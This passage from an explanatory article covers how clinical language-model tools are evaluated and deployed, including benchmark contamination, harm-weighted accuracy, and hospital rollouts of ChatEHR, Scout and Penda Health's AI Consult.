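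Real records contain gaps and contradictions that test builders often remove, as Klang and colleagues did with missing data. When data are missing, models often don't report this, as happened with GPT-5.6 Luna in PatientFlowSynth. Contradictions also cause mistakes. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked 187 statements that Scout made about five patients and found six without proper support. One of the two main causes was that Scout had used old information that a newer note contradicted.

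A model can also fail at another hospital because the codes there are different. A language model handles unfamiliar codes better than CLMBR, which has a fixed vocabulary, but it may still give advice that doesn't suit the clinic. For example, a tool in Kenya at first asked for tests that the clinics didn't offer. BRIE's new questions show that the benchmark stays difficult over time, but all of its patients come from Stanford, so the questions don't show how a model would perform at another hospital.

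A good average can hide poor results for one group of patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of 900 adults and 70% of 100 children. Its overall accuracy is still 89.8%. MIMIC-IV has no children, so a benchmark built on it can't measure accuracy for them. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend planning separate comparisons by age, sex, race and ethnicity before the test begins. BRIE's 68 patients are too few for that, but its results suggest that patients with long histories, who are often the sickest, get less complete answers. When a question depended on facts from far back in the record, average recall fell by 0.16 for models that read as many recent notes as would fit in the prompt.

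The model may also have seen the test data during training, which researchers call contamination. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 models for health records and found that almost all the language models trained on clinical text had used the notes in MIMIC-III. A benchmark built from MIMIC-III tables could therefore test such a model on patients whose notes were in its training data. Developers of general models usually don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't easily rule out contamination unless they test on records of patients who came to hospital after the model's training ended. BRIE's comparison of old and new admissions doesn't measure contamination, though, because the old questions weren't public when the models were trained.

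### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 orders for the diabetes drug metformin, and 100 of them are unsafe because the patient's kidneys are failing. Suppose also that missing an unsafe order does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, which takes a pharmacist a few minutes to check.

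| Tool | Unsafe orders missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 90% | 590 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 90% | 3,040 |
| Never warns | 100 | 0 | 90% | 5,000 |
| Always warns | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B does five times as much harm. B also does more harm than a program that warns about every order. These results depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed order were no worse than a false alarm, A and B would do equal harm. If it were more than 81 times as bad, warning about every order would do less harm than using A.

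McKinney and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which makes this kind of comparison for different limits on how many false alarms are acceptable per correct one. But the calculation assumes that the pharmacist checks the 900th false alarm as carefully as the first, and people who get too many warnings start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

### Assistants in American hospitals

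Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. The tool loads a patient's record into the prompt, mostly in FHIR format, and users choose which data to include. A third of sessions used every available data type, including laboratory results and drug orders. Within about three months, 1,075 users had opened 23,000 sessions.

Shah and colleagues used a language model to check 719 ChatEHR summaries against the records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. In an earlier sample, typical errors were confused laboratory values or vital signs and events in the wrong order. The true rate may be lower. Gao, Balu and colleagues used a similar checker on Scout, and when they reviewed its results for five patients by hand, 11 of the 17 statements it had marked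 as unsupported were supported. If the ChatEHR checker were wrong equally often, the rate would be about 0.8 per summary. However, neither checker was designed to count omissions, which were the main problem in BRIE.

The same hospital can also get very different results from different tasks. In one Stanford pilot, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable. In another, the model drafted nurses' shift reports from charted measurements, drugs and test results, and only one in eight was usable. The second task relied much more on structured data, but it also had a different purpose and different reviewers, so the pilots don't show that structured data caused the lower rate.

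Duke tested Scout in a randomised trial before offering it widely. Scout searches notes as well as structured data such as laboratory values and vital signs, and links each statement to its source. Twenty staff members in seven specialties each completed ten tasks based on real records, five with Scout and five without. Scout cut the typical time per task from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Senior physicians scored the work without knowing which tool the participants had used. With Scout, completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale, and accuracy and relevance were about the same. The trial didn't study patient outcomes.

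At Stanford, Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's chat interface at about $2.2 million a year, assuming that each query saves ten minutes, but nobody measured that saving. The time saved on Duke's tasks was smaller, at 3.6 minutes, though those tasks were deliberately short and longer ones might save more.

The trial also missed some faults. In April 2026, clinicians testing a new discharge summary found that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The testers caught it before the summary went into clinical use, and Duke now instructs Scout to copy doses word for word and never calculate them. A fault that affects one task in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the trial's 100 Scout cases (0.995¹⁰⁰).

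Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians in July 2026. Users can save instructions for repeated tasks, and the evidence required for each task depends on how many people will use it. To share a task with up to about five people, a team must test it on at least five patients with a success rate above 85%. With exactly five patients, all five tests must succeed, but a task that fails for one patient in ten would still pass 59% of the time. The next stage requires at least 30 test runs. By August, users had saved 752 tasks, but only two had completed approval for the whole health system.

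Most other reports from hospitals measure what staff think of a tool. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes automatic summaries for radiation oncology at the Mayo Clinic, where most users who answered a questionnaire said the tool was easy to use and saved time. Staff opinion matters because people won't keep using a tool they dislike, but it doesn't show that the summaries are correct.

### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no healthier patients

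The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record of the current visit while the officer fills it in, including free text and structured fields such as vital signs and drugs. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

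*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o. Then 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. By the paper's figures, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that roughly 48% of visits with the tool had such an error, compared with 55% without it.

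The physicians in the Kenyan study judged only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to add missing information to their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem at two Nigerian clinics by using laboratory tests and having on-site physicians assess the care plans. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the Kenyan study and took part in the analysis.

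In follow-up calls, 3.8% of Penda's patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients responded.

A later trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to the medical news site ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and says that it improved clinical decisions but not short-term outcomes.

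The trial doesn't rule out an effect on health. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference would be at least 0.6 percentage points. The true effect could be a fall in failures from 2.0% to about 1.6%, or a rise to about 2.8%. Most patients recovered with or without the tool, so even a large reduction in errors could prevent only a few failures. Hospital patients are much sicker, so the effect on them could be larger in either direction.

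### From a test to routine use

A hospital can introduce a model in four steps, each of which can reveal problems that the previous one can't. McKinney and colleagues describe gathering evidence in a similar order, from tests on old data to silent running and randomised trials.

| Step | What the hospital does | What it can learn for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective local test | Runs the model on its own past records | Whether the model copes with local codes, gaps and patients |
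| Silent running | Runs it on live records but hides the output | Whether data arrive in time, and how many warnings there are each day |
| Supervised trial | Shows the output to some clinicians, who make the decisions | Whether they act on it, and whether care improves |
| Monitoring | Keeps checking after the launch | Rare errors, unexpected uses and the effects of updates |

Local tests are often small. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected GPT-4.1 to the record database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and gave it six tasks from the infection control team. It consistently chose the right search tools, but the test covered only eight patients and could easily have missed a common problem. Models that do well on average can also make dangerous mistakes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that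 several models retrieved information accurately but made some clinically significant errors, and recommends using the models only to support clinicians.

Silent running tests the model on only the data available at the time. Patient 1042 arrived for her second stay at 9:25, and her high creatinine result is timed at 10:00. If a doctor ordered metformin at 9:40, the latest creatinine value in the record would be the normal one from 5 March. A retrospective test that used all of that day's results would credit the model with a warning it couldn't have given.

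Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians in its comparison group and could see which warnings they would have received. But it had to watch clinicians use the tool to discover that replies came too late to help when many people were working at once. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Running the tool silently at full scale before the launch would probably have revealed the delay.

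A benchmark score wouldn't have shown that clinicians ignored many of AI Consult's warnings. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them, although Penda judged the warnings to be mostly good. Their rate of unresolved warnings fell after Penda introduced coaching and showed them how they compared with their peers. A hospital that installs the same model without similar coaching and feedback might see little benefit.

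Monitoring has to continue because the model, the records and the users' requests all change. Stanford keeps a set of checked answers for each automated task and repeats the test whenever it updates or replaces the model. Open-ended questions are harder to test this way because they have no fixed set of answers. User feedback helps, but only about 5% of ChatEHR's users provide it, and Scout's pilot users rated 4% of its replies. Users also can't report an omission they haven't noticed, so clinicians need to compare a random sample of replies with the full records.
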